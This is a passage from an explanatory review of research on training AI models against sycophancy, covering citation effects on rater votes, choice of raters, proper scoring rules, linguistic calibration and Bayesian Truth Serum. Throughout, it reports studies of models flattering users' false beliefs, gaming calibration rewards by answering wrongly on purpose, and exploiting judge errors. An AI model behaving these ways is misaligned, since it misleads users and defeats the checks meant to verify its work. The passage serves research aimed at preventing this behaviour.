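Many chatbots now cite web pages or research papers, which gives ordinary users some of the evidence that DeepMind gave its raters. But a citation helps only if the rater considers whether it supports the claim. Votes on two platforms suggest that researchers do this better than the general public.

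*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people comparing two chatbots that could search the web. A language model classified the citations in about 800 conversations by whether the cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The study then added the number of citations of each kind to a Bradley-Terry model of the votes. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did a similar analysis of researchers' votes on answers to questions about scientific literature.

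| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | The public, in 136 countries | 102 researchers, and later the wider scientific community |
| Sources | Each chatbot searched the web | Both chatbots received the same scientific papers |
| Effect of supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Effect of irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting ones) |
| Effect of contradicting citations | Not significant | Included above |
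| Effect of the total number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Effect of longer answers | +0.33 | +0.141 |

These effects convert to chances of winning in the same way as the reward gaps in earlier examples. If two answers were otherwise equal, a lead of one unit on the researchers' scale in either supporting or irrelevant citations would give an answer a 57% chance of winning on Search Arena. On SciArena, a similar lead in irrelevant or contradicting citations would reduce the chance to 46%. A reward model trained on the public's votes could therefore learn to favour answers that merely look well sourced.

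Factors other than expertise could also explain the difference. SciArena combined irrelevant and contradicting citations, so its negative figure could come mainly from contradictions. It also removed bold text, bullet points and emojis, which left voters with fewer distractions. The 102 researchers, who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers, also had an hour of training. Their questions concerned scientific literature, where sources matter more than in a request for a recommendation. Both analyses are correlational, so answers with more irrelevant citations may have had other qualities that voters liked.

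Even among experts, the effect of citations depends on what else a study adjusts for. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12,249 SciArena comparisons. They measured the number of citations in an answer separately from their diversity (how evenly the answer drew on different sources), and adjusted for the answer's length and content. A lead of one standard deviation in the number of citations then lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a similar lead in diversity raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller dataset, ResearchQA, PhD holders and students also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list.

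Hou and colleagues tested how AI judges, which could not open the sources, reacted to damaged references, but did not measure whether the sources supported the claims. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose an answer. Swapping the web addresses between references made them only 2 to 4 points less likely to choose it, although a reader who followed those links would have found the wrong papers. The researchers recommend giving human raters clear rules for assessing citations and tools that show the relevant passage, and giving AI judges access to the sources.

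An expert in one field may not be a reliable rater in another. SciArena's researchers voted on literature in fields they knew, but a physicist rating answers about medicine may share the public's misconceptions. Experts can also judge carelessly. When Zhao's team reviewed 133 votes from the wider scientific community, they considered 9% wrong and another 17% debatable.

### Who rates the answer, and what they know about the user

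Developers can also change who rates an answer without making anyone better informed. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when users rate the answers to their own prompts than when independent raters rate them. A user who states a false belief usually holds it, while an independent rater may not share it.

Suppose people who hold a certain false belief choose an answer that agrees with it over a correction 80% of the time, and people who don't hold it do so 35% of the time. The table shows what happens when different people rate the answers.

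| Raters | How often they choose agreement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users who stated the belief | 80% | +1.39 |
| Independent raters, 30% of whom share it | 48.5% | −0.06 |
| Independent raters, 70% of whom share it | 66.5% | +0.69 |

Using independent raters removes the incentive to agree with a misconception if it is uncommon, but only reduces that incentive if most people share the misconception. In that case, the raters would need evidence too, and a majority vote among them would make the problem worse.

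Leaving users out also has a drawback, because only the user knows what the question was meant to achieve. For this reason, Miroyan and colleagues had users judge answers to their own questions. When three experts reviewed 100 of these votes, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. A developer could ask users how satisfied they are and separately ask independent, informed raters whether the answer is correct.

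Independent raters who can see what the user hopes to hear may still favour agreement out of kindness, so a developer could hide the user's opinion from them. In the diazepam example, the rater would see the question "Is it safe to drink wine with diazepam?" without the user's remark that a couple of glasses are surely fine. This would stop raters from rewarding an answer for pleasing that user, although it would not correct raters who share the misconception.

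The answers would also need editing, since an opening such as "You're right" reveals what the user thinks. Even then, a rater who doesn't know what the user believes can't tell whether a correction addresses the actual misunderstanding, or whether it does so tactfully. Hiding the user's opinion therefore suits verdicts on correctness better than ratings of overall quality.

The evidence for these changes is thin. Shapira and colleagues offer their claim about users and independent raters as a conjecture. Neither Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues' comparison of datasets isolated the effect of who rates the answers. The raters in the DeepMind experiment were also independent, and Jain and colleagues did not vary whether those raters could see the user's opinion.

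Researchers who study sycophancy often write two versions of a question, one neutral and one in which the user suggests a wrong answer. They could use these for a direct test by showing raters the same pair of answers under each version and measuring how much the user's suggestion changes the raters' choice. Repeating the test with people who hold the false belief would separate preferring the agreeable answer out of kindness to the user from preferring it because they share the user's mistake.

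### From better verdicts to a better reward

Jain, Irons, Xu and their colleagues all measured how accurately people judged answers but did not train a chatbot on those judgments, so the effect on sycophancy is unknown. The false approval rates from the experiment on threatened animals can still show how much the type of help could change a reward.

Under the earlier threshold rule, an answer earns its satisfaction score (1 for the blunt warning, 4 for the false reassurance) only if raters judge it correct. If raters accepted correct and wrong answers at the rates in that experiment, the average rewards would be as follows.

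| Help given to raters | Blunt warning | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| Three paragraphs | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| One-sided AI explanation | 0.98 | 2.38 |

Only the three paragraphs make the warning more rewarding than the falsehood, and the difference is slight. The figures for agreeable falsehoods could be worse, because Irons and colleagues' participants had no reason to want the wrong answers to be true.

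Training could also weaken this advantage. A chatbot rewarded whenever raters accept its answers may learn to make claims that short extracts seem to support, as GopherCite did with its quotations. Researchers could test this by training matched chatbots on verdicts from either informed or ordinary raters and comparing how often each chatbot agrees with users' mistakes. As with audits, they would need to check the raters again for each new version of the chatbot.

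## Can feedback be scored by the accuracy of the predictions people make?

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" does not show how sure the rater was. A developer can instead ask for the probability that an answer is correct, and score that prediction for accuracy once the truth is known. The developer can use the score to reward raters for predicting what a later check will find. The developer can also use it to reward the language model when people who read its answers make accurate predictions.

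Nobody seems to have scored raters' forecasts while collecting preference data. Researchers have rewarded the model instead, and in one small experiment people then accepted about half as many of its wrong answers.

### Why an honest forecast scores best

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters do best on average by stating their true beliefs. A common example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 article in a weather journal:

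penalty = (forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Suppose a rater believes that an answer has a 60% chance of passing. The rater's expected penalty is

- 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24 for saying 60%, and
- 0.6 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.33 for saying 90%.

In general, a rater who believes the probability is b and reports q expects a penalty of b(1 − b) + (q − b)². The first term reflects the rater's uncertainty, and the second is the extra penalty for reporting something other than b. Some reasonable-looking formulas reward misreporting instead. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, a rater who believed the probability was 60% would expect to lose 0.48 by saying so and only 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

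The log score, another proper rule, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. The rater above would average −0.67 by saying 60% and −0.98 by saying 90%.

These rules reward raters for honestly reporting how confident they are, even though their beliefs may be wrong. A rater who is sincerely 95% sure that wine is safe with diazepam should report 95%, and will get a Brier penalty of 0.90 when the check finds that it is unsafe.

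### Adding a forecast to the rating form

A developer could ask users how satisfied they are with an answer and how likely a fact-checker would be to find it correct. Only the second response would affect their pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that a preference typically has no "true label", so there is nothing to score it against. If a user gave an answer a 40% chance of passing, the developer could use 40% as its correctness score, however satisfied the user was.

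Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to judge correctness separately from satisfaction, but it may not be enough. DeepMind's bonus for accurate fact-checking did not significantly improve overall accuracy among raters working without AI help. Raters also earn the most by predicting the fact-checker's verdict, even when it is wrong. If the fact-checkers share a popular misconception, an informed rater loses money by predicting the correct answer.

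Developers do not need to check every answer, because raters who don't know which ones will be checked have the same incentive on all of them. But they need enough checks for honest raters to reliably score better than those who exaggerate. Suppose one rater says 60% about answers that have a 60% chance of passing, and another says 90% about the same answers. After 10 checks, the exaggerating rater still has a 17% chance of scoring better. After 40 checks, the chance is about 2%. Forty checks would cover a fifth of the answers from someone who rates 200, but only 2% from someone who rates 2,000.

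The choice of answers to check must not depend on the raters' forecasts. If fact-checkers looked only at answers that raters doubted, raters could avoid every check by never expressing doubt. A developer can still check a larger share of the answers that agree with the user, as in an audit, because that agreement does not depend on the rater's forecast.

Good forecasts can also reduce the number of checks an audit needs. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) combines a small set of human labels with many AI-generated ones without biasing the result, and raters' forecasts could replace the AI labels. If the forecasts are right on average and there are many of them, the number of checks needed for a given margin of error is proportional to the average Brier penalty. Suppose 70% of answers are correct. Always forecasting 70% would give an average penalty of 0.21.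 If the raters' forecasts average 0.14, about 333 checks give the same precision as 500 without forecasts.

### What forecasting experiments suggest

In the closest trial, described in part 2 of *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, people predicted what a researcher, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, would conclude about historical claims from a book. The trial did not involve chatbots. Van Nostrand evaluated only a random subset of the claims. The organisers note that they could make this subset as small as they liked, so her time did not limit how many claims people could predict. However, people's scores depend more on luck when fewer claims are checked.

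Part 1 of the same series compares forecasters from a mailing list of people interested in forecasting with forecasters from Positly, a website for recruiting crowdworkers. The combined predictions worked surprisingly well for the first group but not for the second. Companies often use crowdworkers as raters, so a scoring rule alone may not produce useful forecasts. The trial also measured agreement with one researcher's conclusions, which could be wrong.

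Training may help. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, describes an app in which people practise on thousands of questions and see a score after each one. Standard scoring rules confused its users. Under one common version of the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, someone who puts 60% on the wrong answer still gains 0.28 points out of a possible 1. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would turn this into a loss of 0.22 without changing the incentive to be honest.

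Greenberg also recommends limiting how much one bad forecast can lower a person's score and giving feedback within seconds. Such fast feedback is hard to give if a fact-check takes days, so a developer could train raters on golden questions first and use slower checks afterwards. Greenberg bases these recommendations on building and testing the app, not on an experiment comparing people trained with different rules.

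*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) replaces the human forecaster with an AI judge, which estimates the probability that an answer is correct. That probability becomes the reward. The researchers allow 1,024 labelled examples for calibrating the judge before training a model on mathematics problems, and the judge never sees the answer key. As with other automated graders, the model may learn to exploit the judge's errors.

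### Rewarding answers that help people predict

A rater can predict accurately only if the answer gives some sign of how reliable it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people's confidence in models' answers matched the answers' accuracy much less closely than the models' own confidence did. On multiple-choice questions, people mostly erred by trusting the answers too much. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models often sounded completely decisive even when they were very uncertain. Asking them to express uncertainty helped somewhat, but even the best prompts did not make them hedge reliably.

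Another approach is therefore to train the model to write answers from which readers can make good forecasts. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, built a reward for this in four steps:

1. They took a trivia question with a known answer and had a language model turn it into an open-ended request, such as "Write a paragraph about" the topic.
2. The model in training wrote the paragraph.
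3. A reader received the paragraph and the original question, and divided 100% between the possible answers.
4. The model's reward was the log score, ln(probability the reader gave to the correct answer).

This could work against an agreeable falsehood. Suppose a reader of the diazepam conversation is asked whether drinking wine with the medicine is dangerous. The reader gives "yes" a 3% chance after the reassuring answer, 50% after the blunt warning and 80% after the sympathetic warning. The rewards are −3.51, −0.69 and −0.22, respectively. The reader may enjoy the reassurance most, but that doesn't affect the rewards.

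The reward also discourages overstating confidence. If a model choosing between two answers has a 60% chance of being right, a paragraph that leaves the reader 60% sure of its answer gets an average reward of −0.67, compared with −1.85 for one that leaves the reader 99% sure.

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. The first, called summary distillation, taught it to express confidence. They had the model write many paragraphs for each request, and another language model merged these into one. If 90% of the paragraphs identified the band as Alt-J and 5% as Blur, the merged paragraph would express matching confidence in each answer. They then trained Llama to imitate the merged paragraphs. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning with the log score as the reward.

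The second stage needed a forecast for every new paragraph. Collecting these from people would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two small models to imitate a larger model's forecasts. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph and the other gave each a probability. The researchers also penalised probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, because a model that gave every answer a high probability would have inflated the reward.

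For comparison, they trained another copy of Llama on the same questions with a reward for correctness alone. People who read the calibrated model's paragraphs made forecasts that matched actual outcomes significantly better, and their most likely answers were right at least as often. With simulated readers, the advantage also held on science and biomedical questions that the model had not trained on. The calibrated model expressed a wide range of confidence levels, so it had not learned to state its average accuracy every time.

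However, calibration does not require much knowledge. Llama's readers were about as well calibrated as GPT-4's, even though Llama made far more factual errors. A user who needs the right answer gains little from an answer given with only 30% confidence.

### Training a model for its listener

*LACIE* takes a similar approach but asks whether a listener would accept the answer. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had Mistral-7B, another small open model, write ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second copy of the model acted as the listener. The researchers removed the answer itself from each response, so the listener had to decide from the wording alone, and then ranked the results:

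- Best: a correct answer that the listener accepted, or a wrong one that the listener rejected.
- Worse: a correct answer that the listener rejected.
- Worst: a wrong answer that the listener accepted.

The researchers trained the model to prefer higher-ranked responses to lower-ranked ones. Five people then judged the model's answers to 100 new questions, from both before and after training. The researchers left out any question whose answer the person already knew.

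| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Other responses rejected | 10 | 24 |
| False approval rate | 76% | 41% |

The last two rows are calculated from the totals of 79 and 78 responses, counting every response that was not correct as wrong. People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers, while the number of correct answers stayed the same. After training, the model's mistakes were easier to recognise, but it was no more knowledgeable.

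Part of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer. In a larger automated test, the share of questions it did not answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%. Declining is often right when a model doesn't know the answer, but it is different from giving a wrong answer while expressing appropriate doubt. The exact reduction is also uncertain because it was measured with only five people and fewer than 80 questions.

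The most relevant result for agreeable falsehoods comes from TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. An automated judge rated 27% of the original model's answers truthful, compared with 39% after training for correctness alone and 55% after LACIE. The share rated informative fell from 99% to 90%, partly because the model abstained more often. The questions did not include a user who stated the misconception and hoped to hear it confirmed.

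### When a scoring rule rewards wrong answers

LACIE ranks a rejected wrong answer as highly as an accepted correct one. In principle, a model could earn the best rank by answering every question wrongly and with obvious doubt. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues saw no general loss of accuracy on the questions the model answered, but later work shows that this strategy is a real risk when a model's reward depends only on calibration.

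That work uses no reader and scores the model's own stated confidence. If the reward is only the negative Brier penalty, a model that has a 30% chance of being right when it tries its best, and states 30% confidence, has an expected reward of −0.21. It can get the maximum reward of 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. Training with the Brier or log score alone reduced its accuracy to almost zero on all four datasets. On the easy questions in one mathematics dataset, it was right 95% of the time when rewarded for correctness and 0.03% when rewarded by the Brier score. Models trained with such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

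*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) had proposed a solution, which is to add a point for a correct answer:

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²,

where correctness is 1 or 0. A model with a probability p of being right now expects p² if it is honest, so it does better by being right more often. At 30% it expects 0.09, which is more than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. The balance between the two parts matters. If the Brier penalty counts double, the honest expectation at 30% is −0.12 and the deliberate mistake pays again.

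Tan and colleagues found this pattern in practice. On hard questions from a reading dataset with some of the sources removed, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% with the balanced reward and 9.6% with the double penalty. Accuracy fell less on easy questions, so the double penalty seems to have reduced the model's effort mainly where its estimated chance of success was low.

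Band and colleagues' reward avoids this problem because the question and its correct answer are fixed in advance. The reward rises only when the reader assigns more probability to the correct answer, so deliberately writing something false does not help. Raters who predict the result of a check cannot inflate their scores this way either, because they do not write the answers they judge.

### Simulated readers can differ from people

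Band's and Stengel-Eskin's teams both trained their models with simulated readers and tested them on people. The results carried over, but the test conditions made this easier. Band's team told readers to ignore their prior beliefs, and many of the model's paragraphs gave explicit percentages. Stengel-Eskin's team excluded people who knew the answer. A user who wants to believe an agreeable falsehood does not set that belief aside, and may dismiss an answer that gives it a 10% chance of being true.

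*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025), a study of preference training for image explanations, also relied on simulated listeners. It tested whether people could identify birds from descriptions that had helped those listeners, but only for the five species on which the listeners had done best. The study therefore could not show how well people do where the listeners fail.

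In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) compared a language model's answers with those of human readers. They defined the value of a science news article as the improvement in readers' answers to six questions after reading it. When simply told to act as a reader, the model was far more accurate than people and never answered "I do not know". They therefore gave it several personas, made it answer from a short memory of the article, and had it assign a probability to each option, including "I do not know". The overall mix of right, wrong and uncertain answers then closely matched people's, but the model's estimates of how much people would learn about a particular topic were still poor, with a correlation of only about 0.26.

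The simulation was still useful for selecting training articles. People answered 88.1% of questions correctly after reading articles from the resulting model, compared with 85.5% for the strongest alternative. The gain as a share of what readers had left to learn was 0.78, compared with 0.72. The raw gain in scores after reading was not significantly larger, so the benefit was modest.

Testing people before they read shows who already holds a false belief, which is useful for research on agreeable falsehoods. Soós and colleagues recorded wrong answers separately from "I do not know" but scored both as zero. Correcting a misconception therefore raised the score no more than filling a gap in knowledge. Correcting a misconception may be harder, so a developer could give it extra weight.

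### The questions decide what counts

The reader's score depends only on the claims relevant to the question. If the question after the diazepam conversation were "What type of medicine is diazepam?", a reply that correctly called it a sedative but wrongly called wine safe could get full marks. Band and colleagues scored each training paragraph with a single trivia question, so most claims in a paragraph had no direct effect on its reward. Training still improved calibration across whole paragraphs when they tested the model on biographies, but the reward didn't guarantee this.

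In one of those biographies, the calibrated model wrote that it was uncertain whether the racing car designer Rory Byrne was born in Ireland or Scotland, when he was born in South Africa. The hedge is better than a confident error, but it still leaves the reader with two wrong options. Calibrated models also tended to make vaguer claims, which are more likely to be true, and Band and colleagues think this partly explains the models' higher accuracy on biographies.

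*LoVeC* (2025) addresses unscored claims by training models to attach a confidence score to the statements in a long answer. Tan and colleagues describe a method of this kind in which each sentence earns a log score based on its stated confidence and whether a judge finds it correct. This covers more of the answer but relies on the judge for every verdict. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) leaves the original model unchanged and rewrites the expressions of confidence in its answers to match how often similar answers were right.

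A developer could target sycophancy by building the question from the user's own claim. If the user writes that a couple of glasses of wine are surely fine, the reader would have to forecast whether that is true. Band and colleagues did not do this, and it would require ground truth for each claim. The advantage of this method over rewarding correct answers directly is that a correct answer receives less reward if it is too blunt, vague or technical to change the reader's mind.

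### Better predictions may feel worse

People do not always enjoy the answers that best help them judge whether an AI is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged an AI partner's moves in a joint task, with about 42 in each version. When the AI's messages were generic, people rated its wrong moves as at least as likely to be correct as its right ones. When the messages expressed doubt where appropriate, people rated right moves 28 points higher than wrong ones on a 100-point scale. Yet people found the generic version the smoothest to work with and the versions that led to the best decisions the least smooth.

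The gap was only 9 points when the AI chose its own hedges, which is closer to what a developer could deploy. LACIE had a different problem with tone. The trained model answered a question about when the attack on Pearl Harbor took place with the right month, 100% confidence and the word "Duh". Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that such certainty may help people accept correct answers but also annoy them.

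Accuracy and approval do not have to conflict. Readers preferred the *KnowledgeGain* articles to the alternative in 87% of comparisons. But those readers had no stake in the science, and a user who hopes to hear that wine is safe may well prefer an answer that leaves them misinformed. If a developer adds satisfaction to the reward, its weight relative to accuracy matters, just as it does when correctness is rated separately.

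### Equally honest rules can train different models

A developer also has to choose a scoring rule. In theory, the best strategy under any strictly proper rule is to state the true probability. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of rule matters in practice. They trained copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to forecast news events, such as whether a politician would win an election. They used the same 7,076 training questions for every copy but a different scoring rule for each, then tested the copies on 965 other questions.

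| Rule used in training | Average Brier penalty | Calibration error | Average length of response, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

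All five rules improved the forecasts. But the model trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about six times as much as the one trained with the log score and had more than twice its calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The log and Brier models had almost the same average penalty, but for different reasons. The researchers estimated that the log model's forecasts varied less at random, while the Brier model made better use of the available information.

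The log and Brier scores penalise the same mistake by different amounts. Suppose a reader is 99% sure of a falsehood and a better answer would lower that to 90%. The log score would improve by 2.30, about ten times as much as it would for a drop from 60% to 50%. The Brier penalty would fall by 0.17, only about one and a half times as much as it would for the drop from 60% to 50%. The log score therefore rewards a model more for weakening firmly held false beliefs. For human raters, though, it also means that one confident mistake can outweigh months of good forecasts, which is why Greenberg prefers scores with a limit.

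Most of the rules had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three runs each, the small differences in overall performance varied between runs, but the difference in the kinds of error remained. Tan and colleagues found a related effect in models that answer questions and state their confidence. Among rules that do not reward deliberate mistakes, those that penalise overconfidence less tended to produce more overconfident models, and rewarding correctness alone produced the most overconfident ones.

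## Can raters be rewarded for honesty when nobody knows the right answer?

Scoring a forecast requires a later check, which may be too expensive or impossible. Peer prediction needs no known right answer because it scores each person's report by its statistical relation to other people's reports.

Under the right conditions, these methods reward raters for reporting what they sincerely believe, but those beliefs can be false. In a recent experiment, a score of this kind was almost as effective as training on correct answers at stopping a small language model from changing its answers to suit the user. The respondents were samples from the model itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about human raters.

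### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule, called output agreement, pays raters when they give the same verdict as another rater. A rater might think the reassuring answer about wine and diazepam is wrong but expect two-thirds of the others to call it correct. That rater would expect a 33% chance of being paid for an honest verdict and a 67% chance for siding with the majority. The rule therefore encourages raters to report whatever verdict they think is popular, which makes agreeable falsehoods harder to catch.

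In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described a method that corrects for this by scoring what a report implies about the next person's report. But whoever runs it must already know how opinions are likely to vary and how one person's opinion relates to another's. The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in *Science* in 2004, does not require that knowledge because it asks respondents for predictions as well as answers.

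### The two parts of the score

Each respondent answers the question and predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. The score is then

ln(actual share giving the same answer / average predicted share) + α × Σ actual share × ln(own predicted share / actual share),

where the average is a geometric mean, the sum covers all the possible answers, and α sets the weight of the second part.

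The first part is the information score, which is higher for answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. If 60% of raters endorse the claim that wine is safe with diazepam, but everyone had predicted 75%, the endorsers get ln(0.6/0.75) = −0.22 and the others get ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.47. Being in the minority isn't enough to score higher. If everyone had predicted an even split, the endorsers would get 0.18 and the others −0.22.

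The second part, the prediction score, is a proper scoring rule applied to forecasts of the group's answers. Someone who predicted 75% gets

0.6 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.4 × ln(0.25/0.4) = −0.05,

and someone who predicted 60% would get the maximum of 0. With α set to 1, the endorsers' total is −0.28 and the others' is 0.42. Across the whole group, these totals average zero.

### Why an honest answer earns more

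A person's own opinion is some evidence about what other people think. Suppose raters know that the share who consider the wine dangerous is either 40% or 20%, and they initially consider the two equally likely. A rater who considers the wine dangerous should then consider 40% twice as likely as 20%, and so predicts that 33% of raters consider it dangerous. A rater who considers it safe predicts 29%. If the other raters are honest and the group is large, the expected information scores are as follows.

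| What the rater believes | Expected score for answering "dangerous" | Expected score for answering "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Wine is dangerous | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Wine is safe | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Both kinds of rater do better by being honest, including those who consider the wine dangerous and know they are in the minority. Under output agreement, the minority would have done better by lying.

The result depends on several assumptions. Respondents must share a prior, meaning the same initial beliefs about how opinions might be distributed. Their private judgements must be informative, so that holding an opinion changes what a person expects others to think. There must also be enough respondents, and the number needed depends on the prior, which the organiser does not know. Researchers have found cases with only three respondents where a person can expect to earn more by lying. Even when all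 the assumptions hold, honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if the other respondents are honest too. If everyone reversed their answers, they would earn as much as if everyone told the truth.

Honest raters can still be wrong, and the score can favour them over those who are right. If only 20% of the raters in the example turn out to consider the wine dangerous, they score −0.39 despite being correct, and those who believe it is safe score +0.13. The informed raters score lower because fewer people agreed with them than the group had predicted.

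The method could therefore improve preference data when raters approve an answer they suspect is wrong, whether to be polite or to save effort, but not when they sincerely believe a wrong answer. The question raters are asked also matters, because a rater who honestly reports which answer they prefer is still reporting approval, not correctness.

### Training a model on its own answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so researchers can treat a batch of its answers as a group of respondents. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, did this with SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters:

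1. They gave the model a true-or-false question along with the user's opinion about it.
2. The model wrote 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction of the percentage of people who would answer "true".
3. They calculated each response's Bayesian Truth Serum score within the group, with α set to 1.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

The reward used no correct answers and no human ratings. ChatGPT drafted the 1,000 questions, which covered subjects such as science, health and common myths, and the researchers checked them. They used 800 for training and 100 for the final test.

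The researchers asked the model each question with and without the user's opinion. Adding the opinion changed 23% of the model's answers before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without it fell by 2 points, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. The model had apparently learned to keep the answers it would have given without the opinion, rather than learned new facts.

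Mytsyk and colleagues also prove that honest responses score higher on average if the group is large enough and makes the best available predictions. They assume that each response either reports the model's own judgement or, with some fixed probability, repeats the user's view regardless of that judgement.

Honesty earns more on average, but repeating the user's view can earn more on individual questions. In one example, the predictions are split evenly but the model's own judgement favours the user's view 90% of the time. Repeating that view then earns 0.59, compared with 0.37 for honest responses. On a question where the model's own judgement favours the user's view only 10% of the time, repeating it earns −1.61 and honesty still earns 0.37. The exception does little harm because the model's judgement already mostly matched the user's view. However, the proof is about rewards and does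 not show that training will reduce sycophancy.

### Which part of the score did the work?

The researchers repeated the training with different rewards. The table shows the changes, in percentage points, when they tested each model with an ordinary prompt that did not ask for a prediction.

| Reward used in training | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
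| Both parts, equal weight | −19 | +13 |
| Information score alone | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score alone | −14 | +11 |
| Both parts, prediction score doubled | −21 | +16 |
| Both parts, information score doubled | −14 | +12 |
| Correct answers only | −18 | +17 |

The information score failed when used alone because nothing kept the predictions accurate. The model ended up giving the same answer to every question. Such a model can appear free of sycophancy because it ignores the user as well as the question. When the researchers tested it with the training prompt, the share of answers changed by the user's opinion fell by 24 points, but accuracy fell by 25 points.

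The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score does not depend on the response's own answer. The training prompt told the model that it would be rewarded for answers more common than expected, which alone may have discouraged agreement. Responses that match the majority may also tend to predict the group better. Mytsyk and colleagues tested neither explanation.

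They also tried other peer-prediction scores, including Peer Truth Serum, which requires no predictions. It rewards a response for matching another one, and the reward is larger if that answer has been rare in the model's earlier responses to the same question. It reduced the share of changed answers by 15 points and raised accuracy under pressure by 14 points.

Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has a stronger guarantee, making honest answers the best strategy even in groups as small as three, but it did worse. The share of changed answers rose by 11 points and accuracy fell by 13 points. A randomised version left the share almost unchanged and lowered accuracy by 5 points.

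Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy falls when a score gives higher rewards for rarer answers, whether or not it guarantees that honesty is the best strategy. But the robust version compares each response with only two others, which makes its rewards noisier and could alone explain its failure. The prediction score also reduced sycophancy without giving extra rewards for rare answers, which counts against the conjecture.

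The main result was also weaker on other models. With the ordinary prompt, the share of answers changed by the user's opinion rose by 1 to 3 points for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. It fell by 9 points for Phi-3-mini, but that model later collapsed into giving one answer, so the researchers had to use the correct answers to choose an earlier version by hand. Qwen3-4B had less room to improve, since the user's opinion changed only 10% of its answers before training.

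A second test used five-turn conversations in which the user kept pushing back. After training, all five models held their position longer, by 0.2 to 1.0 turns on average, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them. But in two of the three types of conversation, a model that always gave the same answer would also have scored well.

### The price of doing without correct answers

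Mytsyk and colleagues compared their method with three earlier ones that need correct answers. The first trains the model on examples where the user's opinion doesn't affect the right answer. The second, pinpoint tuning, adjusts only the parts of the network most responsible for sycophancy. The third, SMART, searches for good chains of reasoning and trains the model on them.

| Method | Answers changed by the user's opinion after training | Change in accuracy with the opinion present | Computing operations, in units of 10¹⁷ |
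|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Truth Serum | 4% | +13 points | 9.37 |
| Examples with irrelevant opinions | 1% | +22 points | 0.11 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 points | 0.11 |
| SMART | 17% | 0 | at least 1.10 |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 5% | +17 points | 6.85 |

Two of the methods that used correct answers did slightly better than the truth serum with about an eightieth of the computation. The truth serum needs more because the model writes 64 responses to every question. A smaller group might work as well, but the researchers did not try one. With pinpoint tuning, however, accuracy under pressure fell by 12 points when the prompt also asked for a prediction, while the truth serum improved accuracy with both prompts.

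A developer who already has several hundred correct answers therefore has little reason to use the truth serum. It is better suited to subjects with no answer key, but the researchers tested it on questions with known answers so that they could measure accuracy. They also trained each model only once, and all the models had 3 to 4 billion parameters. They warn that if a model's belief is wrong, the same reward would preserve the error.

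### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

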